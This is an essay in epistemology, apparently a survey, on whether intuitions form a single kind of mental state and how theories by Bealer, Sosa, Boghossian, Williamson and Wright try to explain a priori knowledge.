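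The 2004 study also included stories based on another of Kripke's examples, the biblical Jonah, in which nobody had done what the speaker believes the bearer of the name did. The Western and Chinese students gave similar answers to these stories. So even "intuitions about names" may be too broad a category to generalise about.

The contrast between intuitions about knowledge and intuitions about names is a good reason not to generalize about whether intuitions vary across cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Joshua Knobe has collected extensive evidence that, contrary to many early studies, intuitions are surprisingly stable across sexes, cultures and levels of education. If so, the Gödel case may be unusual, and a critic who took it as typical would be making the same mistake as a geologist who generalized from one of the two minerals called jade to the other.

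But the contrast does not show that two different processes are at work, because one process can give uniform answers to most questions and divided answers to a few hard ones. In 2015 millions of people argued about a photograph of a dress, which some saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. They would have agreed about the colours of nearly everything else, and nobody concluded that seeing the dress was a different kind of state from seeing other things. Conversely, people might agree as much about knowledge as about arithmetic while using different processes for each.

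Disagreement between groups may also hide a conflict within each person. Knobe argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that when a thought experiment produces powerful intuitions on both sides, this is mainly because individual people have both. If that is true of the Gödel case, most readers may feel some pull towards each answer, and cultures may differ in which pull usually wins. Counting the answers could not distinguish this from a difference in which intuitions people have.

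Agreement between groups doesn't show that they are right either. Rutgers' *In the Nature Versus Nurture Debate, Intuition Is a Common Denominator* describes a study in which adults in six countries largely agreed about which of children's mental abilities are innate, even where their shared view conflicts with the scientific evidence.

### One state with many causes

Defenders of a single kind of intuition can accept everything Nado says about processes. Vision starts with light in the eye and touch with pressure on the skin, but both produce perceptual experience. Likewise, mindreading and whatever process lies behind the comprehension principle might produce the same kind of conscious state, in which a claim seems true. Bengson similarly says that intuition and perception are the same kind of state "at a certain level of abstraction".

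Chudnoff develops this reply by arguing that intuitions are united by what they are like, not by how they come about. For example, he considers the claim that any non-empty set of natural numbers has a smallest member. Someone who derives this from a proof accepts it because of the reasons the proof gives. But they can also picture the numbers in a row and notice that, whichever ones they pick out, one must be furthest to the left. The claim then seems true on its own merits. Reaching this point may take effort, but Chudnoff thinks the resulting intuition is the same kind of state as one that comes at once.

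The reply does show that we cannot tell how many kinds of state there are by counting the processes that produce them. Lightning and a dropped match can both start a fire, and what firefighters learn from one fire can help them with the other. The question is then which findings carry over. Some findings about vision also hold for touch. The Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, also affects people who feel raised lines with their fingers. But we can't infer anything about someone's sense of touch from their colour-blindness. So perceptual experience may be a real kind for some purposes, even though facts about the reliability of one sense do not extend to another.

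If intuitions are like this, Bealer and his allies could be right that they form one kind of conscious state, and Nado could also be right that it is pointless to ask how reliable they are as a group. Facts about the state itself, such as whether it can persist after belief is gone, might still carry over from some intuitions to others.

The reply needs evidence that the different processes produce the same kind of state, and that evidence is thin. McGahhey and Van Leeuwen accept Nado's claim that the states people call intuitions are very diverse, so they limit their theory to responses to thought experiments. If Gettier's readers have only a vague feeling that something is wrong, while Bealer is drawn to a definite claim about sets, then the conscious states differ as well as their causes. Researchers could test whether intuitions in each domain persist in the same way despite contrary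 beliefs. For example, they could ask whether the ball's curved path still seems right to physics students who know that it is straight, and whether Smith still seems to lack knowledge to people who have come to believe that he has it.

Experiences that feel similar may also improve in different ways. Chudnoff describes a novice who thinks two physics problems are alike because both involve a slope, until an expert explains that they call for different laws. The problems then seem different to the novice too, so the expert has given him a new intuition. But Chudnoff thinks that when an expert birdwatcher points out the markings of an American robin, the novice sees the markings and agrees about the species, yet the bird will not look like a robin to him without practice. If Chudnoff is right, a finding about how perception improves would not carry over to intuition, even though he thinks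 the two have similar phenomenology.

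## Does any account explain a priori knowledge?

Nado and her critics disagree about how many kinds of intuition there are partly because philosophers rely on intuitions for knowledge. Most people who consider the claim that nothing is red and green all over at the same time accept it immediately, without inspecting any surfaces. Smith is imaginary, so nobody could inspect him either, yet most readers think they know that he lacks knowledge. An account of a priori knowledge has to explain why just thinking about such claims gives people a good reason to believe them.

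Experience plays some part, since someone who had never seen colours might not fully understand the claim about red and green. But experience may let a person understand a claim without being their evidence for it. Boghossian, in *Do We Have Reason to Doubt the Importance of the Distinction*, contrasts "It's sunny" with "If it's sunny, then it's sunny". A person needs some experience to learn what "sunny" means, but once they understand both sentences, they need to look out of the window to check the first and not the second.

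Bealer, Sosa and the philosophers who think that intuitions present claims as true have each tried to explain a priori knowledge. Two questions help to compare their explanations. The first is whether the argument for an explanation relies on intuitions, since that would give someone who doubts intuitions no reason to accept it. The second is whether the explanation requires intuitions to be a distinct kind of state, or would work just as well with judgments or inclinations to judge.

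### A tie to the truth that could not have failed

Tree rings are evidence of a tree's age only because other evidence connects the two. Bealer calls a source of evidence basic if it does not depend on another source in this way, and he thinks experience and intuition are both basic. A natural suggestion is that a source is basic if it reliably leads to the truth.

Bealer argues that this is not enough. He imagines a creature that guesses at extremely difficult mathematical claims. Much cleverer beings on a distant planet have worked out which claims are true, and by a law of nature the creature picks up the answers telepathically. Its guesses are always right, although nobody on its own planet could ever prove any of the claims. Bealer thinks guessing is clearly not a basic source of evidence for this creature. It would not become one even if the ability had evolved because it was useful.

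The guesses match the truth only because of how the creature's world happens to work. Bealer concludes that a basic source must have a tie to the truth that could not have failed, and he calls this view modal reliabilism ("modal" means concerned with what is possible or necessary). On his final definition, a source is basic if and only if the following holds for mental conditions of some suitably high quality:

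Necessarily, if someone in those conditions built a theory from the claims the source gave them, the theory would correctly classify most of those claims as true or false.

The cognitive conditions include intelligence, memory and attention. The definition allows false intuitions. Bealer's intuition that there is a set for every condition is false, but it does not count against intuition as a source, because a good theory of sets classifies it as false.

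The definition needs a restriction, however. Anyone who believes that there is no largest prime number has a true belief, because there could not be one. Yet a hypnotist might have planted the belief, so holding it is not evidence that it is true. Bealer answers that only natural attitudes, such as believing, guessing and intuiting, can be sources of evidence, and that believing one particular claim is not a natural attitude. He therefore needs intuition to be an attitude in its own right. If intuitions were just beliefs formed in a special way, he would have to explain why they made up a natural attitude when beliefs about the largest prime did not.

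### Understanding a concept

Bealer explains why intuition has such a tie to the truth by appealing to what it takes to understand a concept. *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* describes a woman who introduces the word "multigon" and applies it to pentagons, octagons and other figures with many sides. She has never considered whether a triangle is a multigon. Suppose that she fully understands her concept, and that her word stands either for all closed figures with straight sides or only for those with at least five. On reflection, it will seem to her that a triangle can be a multigon if the word has the first meaning, and that it cannot if the word has the second. Bealer says that if her intuitions did not match her concept in this way, either she had no definite concept or she was not thinking normally.

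He generalises from such cases. Roughly, someone fully understands a concept only if they, or someone in the same situation, could reach a point where their intuitions supported the truth about it and would keep doing so however much their thinking improved. (He adds conditions for concepts such as water, whose chemical nature nobody could discover by reflection.) So if a reader fully understands what knowledge is, then with enough intelligence and care their intuitions would settle whether Smith has it.

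This may seem circular, as if full understanding were defined as whatever produces true intuitions and then used to explain why intuitions are true. Bealer can reply that full understanding is the underlying condition that makes true intuitions possible, as the structure of salt allows it to dissolve. But a chemist can describe the structure of salt without referring to its dissolving, whereas Bealer describes full understanding mainly by the intuitions it would lead to.

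The guarantee is also limited to people whose thinking is far better than ours. Bealer says that humans may approach that standard only by working together for generations, if at all. He adds that we come closer to it with elementary claims, but the comprehension principle seems about as elementary as a claim about sets can be, and it misled Frege. Bealer's account therefore implies that such thinkers' intuitions would settle whether Smith knows, but it doesn't show that the intuitions of Gettier's readers have settled it.

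The story of the multigon doesn't require a special state either. If the woman merely judged that a triangle can be a multigon, because of how she understood the word, her judgment would be just as good a sign of what she meant. Ludwig and Pickford, who explain intuitions as judgments that come from competence with concepts, could accept the whole story.

### The circularity objection

Bealer relies on intuition when he denies that the telepathic guesses are evidence, and again when he describes what would seem true to the woman. He admits this, describing his defence of intuition's tie to the truth as "ultimately resting on intuitions". Someone who doubts intuition can reasonably ask why they should accept such a defence.

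Bealer answers that the doubters are worse off. Radical empiricists hold that only experience and observation are evidence. He compares them with imaginary "visualists", who hold that only sight is evidence and therefore ignore touch. The visualists would be wrong to stop trusting touch just because a theory built from sight alone gave them no reason to think it reliable, since touch is as basic as sight. By contrast, people who had come to treat a king's pronouncements as evidence could fairly reject those pronouncements if a theory built from their other evidence did not support them, since a king's word is less basic than experience. Bealer thinks that intuition is like touch in this respect, and not like the king's word.

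Casullo, in *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori*, objects to this reply. Bealer uses intuition to decide which sources are basic. If the king's subjects find it intuitive that his word is as basic as their eyesight, Bealer's method gives them no way to reject him as a source. People who do not share their intuition can reject him, but neither group can use the method to persuade the other. Casullo calls this the Stalemate Problem, and concludes that philosophers who accept intuition can defend their standards of evidence no better than empiricists can defend theirs.

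The objection shows that Bealer cannot convince a determined doubter, but not that intuition is unreliable, since a defence of eyesight would fail in the same way against someone who refused to trust their eyes.

Casullo also doubts Bealer has shown that the verdict on Smith is a priori. Bealer separates a priori intuitions from physical ones by whether the claim seems necessary. But a state is a priori evidence only if it does not come from experience, and nobody can tell where a state came from just by noticing what it is like. If Devitt is right, the verdict comes from a lifetime of dealing with people who know things, however necessary it may seem. Casullo thinks only empirical research could settle where the verdict comes from. He also thinks Kornblith needs empirical evidence for his claim that background knowledge shapes our intuitions.

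### Justification by competence

As Boghossian describes it, Sosa's answer to the demand is that an intuition can justify a belief if and only if it comes from a competence to tell whether a claim is true just by understanding it. A child who can add and a child who guesses may both answer 12 when asked for 5 + 7, but only the child who can add uses a skill to get it.

Sosa takes an intuition to be an attraction to assent, so he does not need a special kind of state. His account also avoids the circle at first, because a person can be justified by a competence without having shown that they have it, much as children learn from what they see before anyone has tested their eyes. The circle returns if someone asks whether people have a competence for telling who knows things. To find out, we would have to compare people's intuitions about knowledge with the facts, and we may have no way to discover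 those facts except through more intuitions.

Boghossian objects that Sosa puts the foundation in the wrong place. People can have good or bad reasons for being attracted to a claim, so the attraction itself seems to need justification, whereas the look of the Müller-Lyer lines does not, because it makes no sense to ask whether a person was justified in having them look unequal. Sosa replies that there are two kinds of foundational justification and that his account supplies one of them, but Boghossian says he does not really understand the distinction. He also denies that reliability justifies a belief, since BonJour's clairvoyant is reliable about the President's whereabouts but is aware of no reason for his belief.

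Boghossian's other objection is that understanding does not explain all a priori knowledge. A person could have the concept of red without the concept of green, or the reverse, so the claim that nothing is both red and green all over is not part of understanding either one. Having both concepts, he says, is just having each of them, so it takes some further insight to justify the claim.

This argument is inadequate. Someone can know what a cube is without knowing what a sphere is, and vice versa. Yet anyone who understands both can work out that nothing is both, because a cube has flat faces and a sphere has none. Boghossian could answer that red and green have no definitions from which we could work out that nothing is both. That is a better reason than his own for doubting that understanding explains the claim.

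Moral claims are a harder case for Sosa. Boghossian (2020), in *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, adapts an argument from G. E. Moore. If someone's concept of wrongness included the rule that it is wrong to ignore pain one could easily relieve, we could still sensibly ask whether this was the correct concept of wrongness, the one that picks out acts that really deserve condemnation. It would make no sense to ask whether someone's concept of a quadrilateral was correct in this way. Boghossian concludes that understanding what "wrong" means does not justify any substantive moral principle. So if we know a priori that it is wrong to hurt babies for fun, something else must justify that belief, and he thinks it is intuition.

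### Justification by presentation

Chudnoff and Bengson think an intuition gives prima facie justification for believing a claim because it presents the claim as true, just as seeming to see rain gives prima facie justification for believing it is raining.

Boghossian holds a similar view about seemings, writing, "If we cannot start with seemings, we cannot start anywhere." He says that the justification is a priori because it does not depend on perception. The seeming can outweigh an established theory when the claim seems not just true but obviously true. In his view, finding a claim obvious means taking it that any competent, rational person would accept it without evidence. Unlike Bengson, he thinks that a presentation could not justify a belief if the person cannot state its content. An example is the moral philosopher's sense of something she could not name until she read the word "unfitting".

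This account needs intuitions to be distinct from inclinations to judge. Being inclined to believe something is not usually a reason to believe it, so if an intuition were only an inclination, it would be hard to see why it justified anything.

The account is circular only when someone asks what justifies the account itself. A person can rely on a seeming without first showing that seemings are reliable. But if we ask why we should believe that seemings of every kind justify beliefs, the likely answer is that this seems true on reflection. It may seem equally true to an empiricist that only the senses justify beliefs about the world, so Casullo's stalemate could arise here too.

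Williamson raises a more troubling question in *Debating the A Priori*, his book with Boghossian. He asks what would stop a consistent Nazi's bigoted seemings from justifying his bigoted beliefs and, if nothing would, what would stop those beliefs from justifying the corresponding actions. Boghossian had already pointed out that prejudice can distort what people see, and that nobody concludes from this that seeing gives no prima facie justification. That is a fair reply if a person has other experiences that could correct the distorted ones. But the Nazi is consistent, so his other moral seemings will not correct him. Boghossian has also argued that understanding the word "wrong" does not settle which acts are wrong, so he cannot say that the Nazi has misunderstood the word.

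Even if seemings can justify beliefs without proof that they are reliable, evidence that seemings are unreliable would undermine that justification. Hartry Field, developing a problem raised by Paul Benacerraf, asked how our beliefs about numbers could track the truth, given that numbers have no effect on us. Boghossian outlines an evolutionary explanation in reply. Being able to think fairly reliably about what follows from what would help creatures survive, so if they made these judgments by intuition, evolution would favour reliable intuitions. He claims only that such an explanation is possible.

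Bealer had already imagined a species whose intuitions about what is possible are usually false, but whose mistakes are so systematic that their practical reasoning works as well as ours. Natural selection would not favour us over them. So evolution might explain why people are reliable about simple inferences, but it probably cannot explain by itself why they would be reliable about remote possibilities.

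### Can understanding justify a belief by itself?

Boghossian used to hope that understanding alone could explain a priori justification, without any appeal to intuition. He and Williamson argued about this for some twenty years, and their book collects the papers. In its later chapters, Boghossian distinguishes two ways in which understanding might justify a belief:

- On a constitutive account, being disposed to accept a claim is part of understanding it. For example, someone with no disposition to accept "If Mary ate the apple and the pear, then Mary ate the apple" would not understand "and".
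- On a basis account, understanding a claim gives a person a good reason to accept it. For example, someone who knows that a quadrilateral is a closed figure with four straight sides can work out that it has four interior angles, though the definition does not mention angles.

Boghossian thinks that understanding a claim cannot both consist partly in a disposition to believe it and be a reason for accepting it, because a disposition to believe something is not in general a good reason to believe it. The constitutive account, on which understanding some claims does consist partly in such a disposition, therefore needs a principle that if accepting a claim is part of understanding it, anyone who understands it is entitled to accept it. He grants that it is a real question whether any such principle is true.

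Williamson denies that there is any claim people must be disposed to accept in order to understand it. He imagines an expert in logic who understands "and" as well as anyone but comes to reject the inference "A and B, so A" for theoretical reasons. Boghossian replies that a person can find an inference compelling in itself without finding it compelling all things considered. He borrows Christopher Peacocke's term *primitively compelling* for an inference that a person finds compelling, but not because of anything else they believe. The expert may still find "A and B, so A" primitively compelling and reject it only because of her theory.

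Williamson answers that she could gradually lose even her disposition to accept the inference, as people lose old habits, and still understand "and". She would remember what it was like to accept the inference, expect other people to accept it, and be able to explain to them why she thought they were mistaken. She would feel as if she had struggled free of a prejudice she grew up with.

Boghossian calls this expert Vanna, and says that Williamson fails to distinguish two ways in which she might lose the disposition. If her theory stops her from being disposed to accept the inference, but it still looks right to her in itself, she is not a counterexample. If the inference no longer looks right to her even in itself, and she cannot see why anyone finds it compelling, it is no longer clear that she means what we mean by "and". We would not say that a child had grasped the word if she saw no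 reason at all to think that Mary ate the apple, given that Mary ate the apple and the pear. It is no insult to an expert to say that her concept has changed, as the concept expressed by "simultaneous" did after Einstein's theory of relativity.

Unlike the child, Vanna has used the word correctly for years and can still talk about it with other people. That may be enough for her to keep the concept, but it is hard to say what would settle the question.

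The philosopher Paolo Casalegno described a case that does not depend on an expert. Mary has a disability that prevents her from making any inferences, but she can look at a scene and correctly say "The box is red and the book is blue". She seems to mean what everyone else means by "and". Boghossian replies that she may have the concept without having fully mastered it. He adds that if describing scenes is another way to master the word, understanding it would still require some skill in using it.

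In *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, a review of the book, Wright (2023) argues that both men took too much for granted. For Wright, understanding a concept means knowing its proper use, which people can know without being disposed to use the concept themselves. For example, people can understand the insulting word "Boche" and refuse to apply it to Germans. But unless people have a reason to opt out, they should follow the rules for the words they use. So someone who infers "A" from "A and B" is not being irresponsible. Wright adds that this is less than having evidence for the conclusion, and that Boghossian still needs to show how the one leads to the other.

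### Verdicts that nobody works out

Boghossian thinks that the basis account needs intuition, because people accept some a priori claims without working them out. We can infer from the definition of a quadrilateral that it has four interior angles. The thinker in Chudnoff's example uses imagination, not a definition, to work out that two circles cannot meet at three points. In both cases the person has some idea of why the claim is true.

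The verdict on Smith is different. Readers can explain why Smith's belief is true and justified, but when it first strikes them that he does not know, they cannot say what is missing. The only definition of knowledge they have implies that he does know. They may later guess that he lacks knowledge because his reasoning contains a false step, or because his method could easily have led him to a false belief. Boghossian says the verdict would still count against the definition even if every such guess were wrong.

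His argument that intuition must come in here runs roughly as follows:

1. Readers' understanding of knowledge justifies their verdict that Smith does not know.
2. It does not do this by giving them premises from which they infer the verdict.
3. Whatever justifies the verdict must be something readers are conscious of.
4. An inclination to make the verdict would not justify it.
5. So their understanding must justify it by giving them some other conscious state, the intuition that Smith does not know.

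He adds that the concept of knowledge may be like moral concepts. If so, understanding alone would not justify the verdict, and intuition would matter even more.

Someone might reject the second step and say that readers unconsciously infer the verdict from a theory of knowledge they hold but cannot state. Boghossian replies that this theory would also need justification, which he thinks intuition would have to provide. He also asks why people trust the unstated theory over the definition, when in physics they do the opposite. People tend to expect a bomb dropped from a plane to fall straight down, but they believe physicists who say it keeps moving forward as it falls. If Gettier had exposed only a clash between an unstated theory and a stated one, readers could have kept the stated one.

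This question is just as hard to answer if the verdict is a seeming. Even if it vividly seems to someone that the bomb will drop straight down, they should believe the physicists. Perhaps the difference is that physicists had experiments to support their theory, while the main support for the old definition of knowledge was that it fitted people's judgments about who knows what. If so, readers were right to give up the definition whether their verdicts were seemings, judgments or the products of an unstated theory. Boghossian acknowledges that he has not yet shown that seemings avoid the difficulty, and calls doing so a huge task for another occasion.

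### The birthday invitation

Williamson also argues that even if intuitions existed and justified beliefs, they would not explain what is special about a priori knowledge. In his example, as Boghossian reports it, you receive an invitation to Donald Trump's birthday party and immediately have the intuition that you should not accept it, without working this out from anything. Yet by ordinary standards, how to answer an invitation is not an a priori matter.

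Boghossian's first reply is that the example is unrealistic. Someone who reacted this way would normally be relying on an opinion of Trump's character and a general principle, such as that one ought not to celebrate the birth of someone evil. Only the principle is a priori. His second reply is that if someone had the intuition without relying on any such opinion, it would not justify their belief, because intuitions justify only a priori propositions. By this he means propositions that someone *can* be justified in believing without perception.

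That definition alone does not exclude the invitation, since whether a person can be justified, without perception, in declining it depends on what intuitions can justify. But Boghossian has a further reason for the restriction. Perception responds causally to our surroundings, so it is well suited to justifying claims about how things happen to be. Intuition does not, so if it is suited to justifying anything, it is suited to claims whose truth does not depend on how things happen to be. This would also explain why the mother's sense that her son is innocent, however strong, does not give her a priori justification.

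But then a seeming is not enough by itself to justify a belief. Two claims might seem equally true to someone, and on this view only one of the seemings would justify a belief, because of what the claim was about. In 2016 Boghossian had said that if something seems true to him, he is prima facie justified in believing it. He must now either restrict that principle or say that the intuition about the invitation does give some justification, which would be Williamson's point.

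### Is there anything special to explain?

Williamson thinks that the demand for an explanation rests on a mistake. He accepts that people can sort examples of knowledge into a priori and a posteriori, which means dependent on experience. But he thinks that this distinction marks no deep difference in how people know things. He argues from two claims:

- All crimson things are red.
- All recent volumes of *Who's Who* are red.

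Suppose a man has learned from samples to apply the words "crimson" and "red", but has never considered whether crimson things are red. He imagines something crimson, judges that it is red, and concludes that all crimson things are. Most philosophers would call this a priori knowledge. Suppose he has also learned from samples to recognise recent volumes of *Who's Who*, a reference book about prominent people. He imagines one, judges that it is red, and concludes that they all are. This would normally count as a posteriori knowledge. But Williamson says that the man has used the same skills in the same way in both cases. Experience trained his imagination as well as enabling him to understand the words, but he did not recall any particular thing he had seen as evidence.

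Boghossian (2020), in *Williamson on the Distinction between the A Priori and the A Posteriori*, replies that the man cannot learn the colour of all the books by imagining one unless he already has reason to think that they share a colour and that the one he imagines is typical. If he does, he is probably remembering what the books look like. Boghossian adds that even if imagining a book did work, it would be a very unusual way to learn the colour of books, and so would show little about empirical knowledge in general.

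Wright broadly agrees, and uses a better example than crimson. A man imagines turning a square through 45 degrees so that it stands on one corner, and concludes that all squares are diamonds. His conclusion depends on the background claim that any square could be turned in the same way, just as the conclusion about *Who's Who* depends on the claim that the publishers use the same colour for every volume. If he doubted the claim about the publishers, he would have to telephone them or visit a library. But he could settle a doubt about squares just by thinking, and it would be idiotic to test the claim on a series of paper squares.

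Williamson might say that the man can take both background claims for granted unless he has reason to doubt them. Wright replies by considering a case where the man holds real objects. If he held one volume of *Who's Who*, he would need evidence that it was typical before drawing a conclusion about the others, but if he held one paper square, he would need no such evidence from experience. Wright sees no reason why this should change when the man only imagines the objects.

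The reply shows that people would answer doubts about the two conclusions differently. It does not explain how someone can tell from one square what is true of all of them, which Wright counts among the hardest questions about a priori knowledge. Boghossian does not claim to have an explanation. He says philosophers are still very much in the dark about how people come to know things a priori, and asks why Williamson is so impatient for an answer.

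Wright doubts that introspection will settle whether there are intellectual seemings. He points out that Williamson also has something to explain, because if we know that it is wrong to torture innocent people for pleasure, something must make us reliable about such matters. He thinks the question of how the mind arrives at such knowledge is more fundamental than whether a special state lies behind it.

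Boghossian's view makes that question difficult. If understanding the word "wrong" does not tell us which acts are wrong, we have to learn through intuition about a property whose nature our concept leaves open. The ordinary concept of water also left water's chemical nature open, but chemists could start from the features by which people recognised water, such as falling as rain, and look for what explained them. On Boghossian's view, the concept of wrongness supplies no such features. Wright thinks this gives some support to the old complaint that intuition is mysterious, though he adds that the mystery arises only from combining Boghossian's claim about moral concepts with the claim that we have moral knowledge. Someone could avoid the mystery by giving up either claim, but they would still have to explain how we know that nothing is red and green all over.
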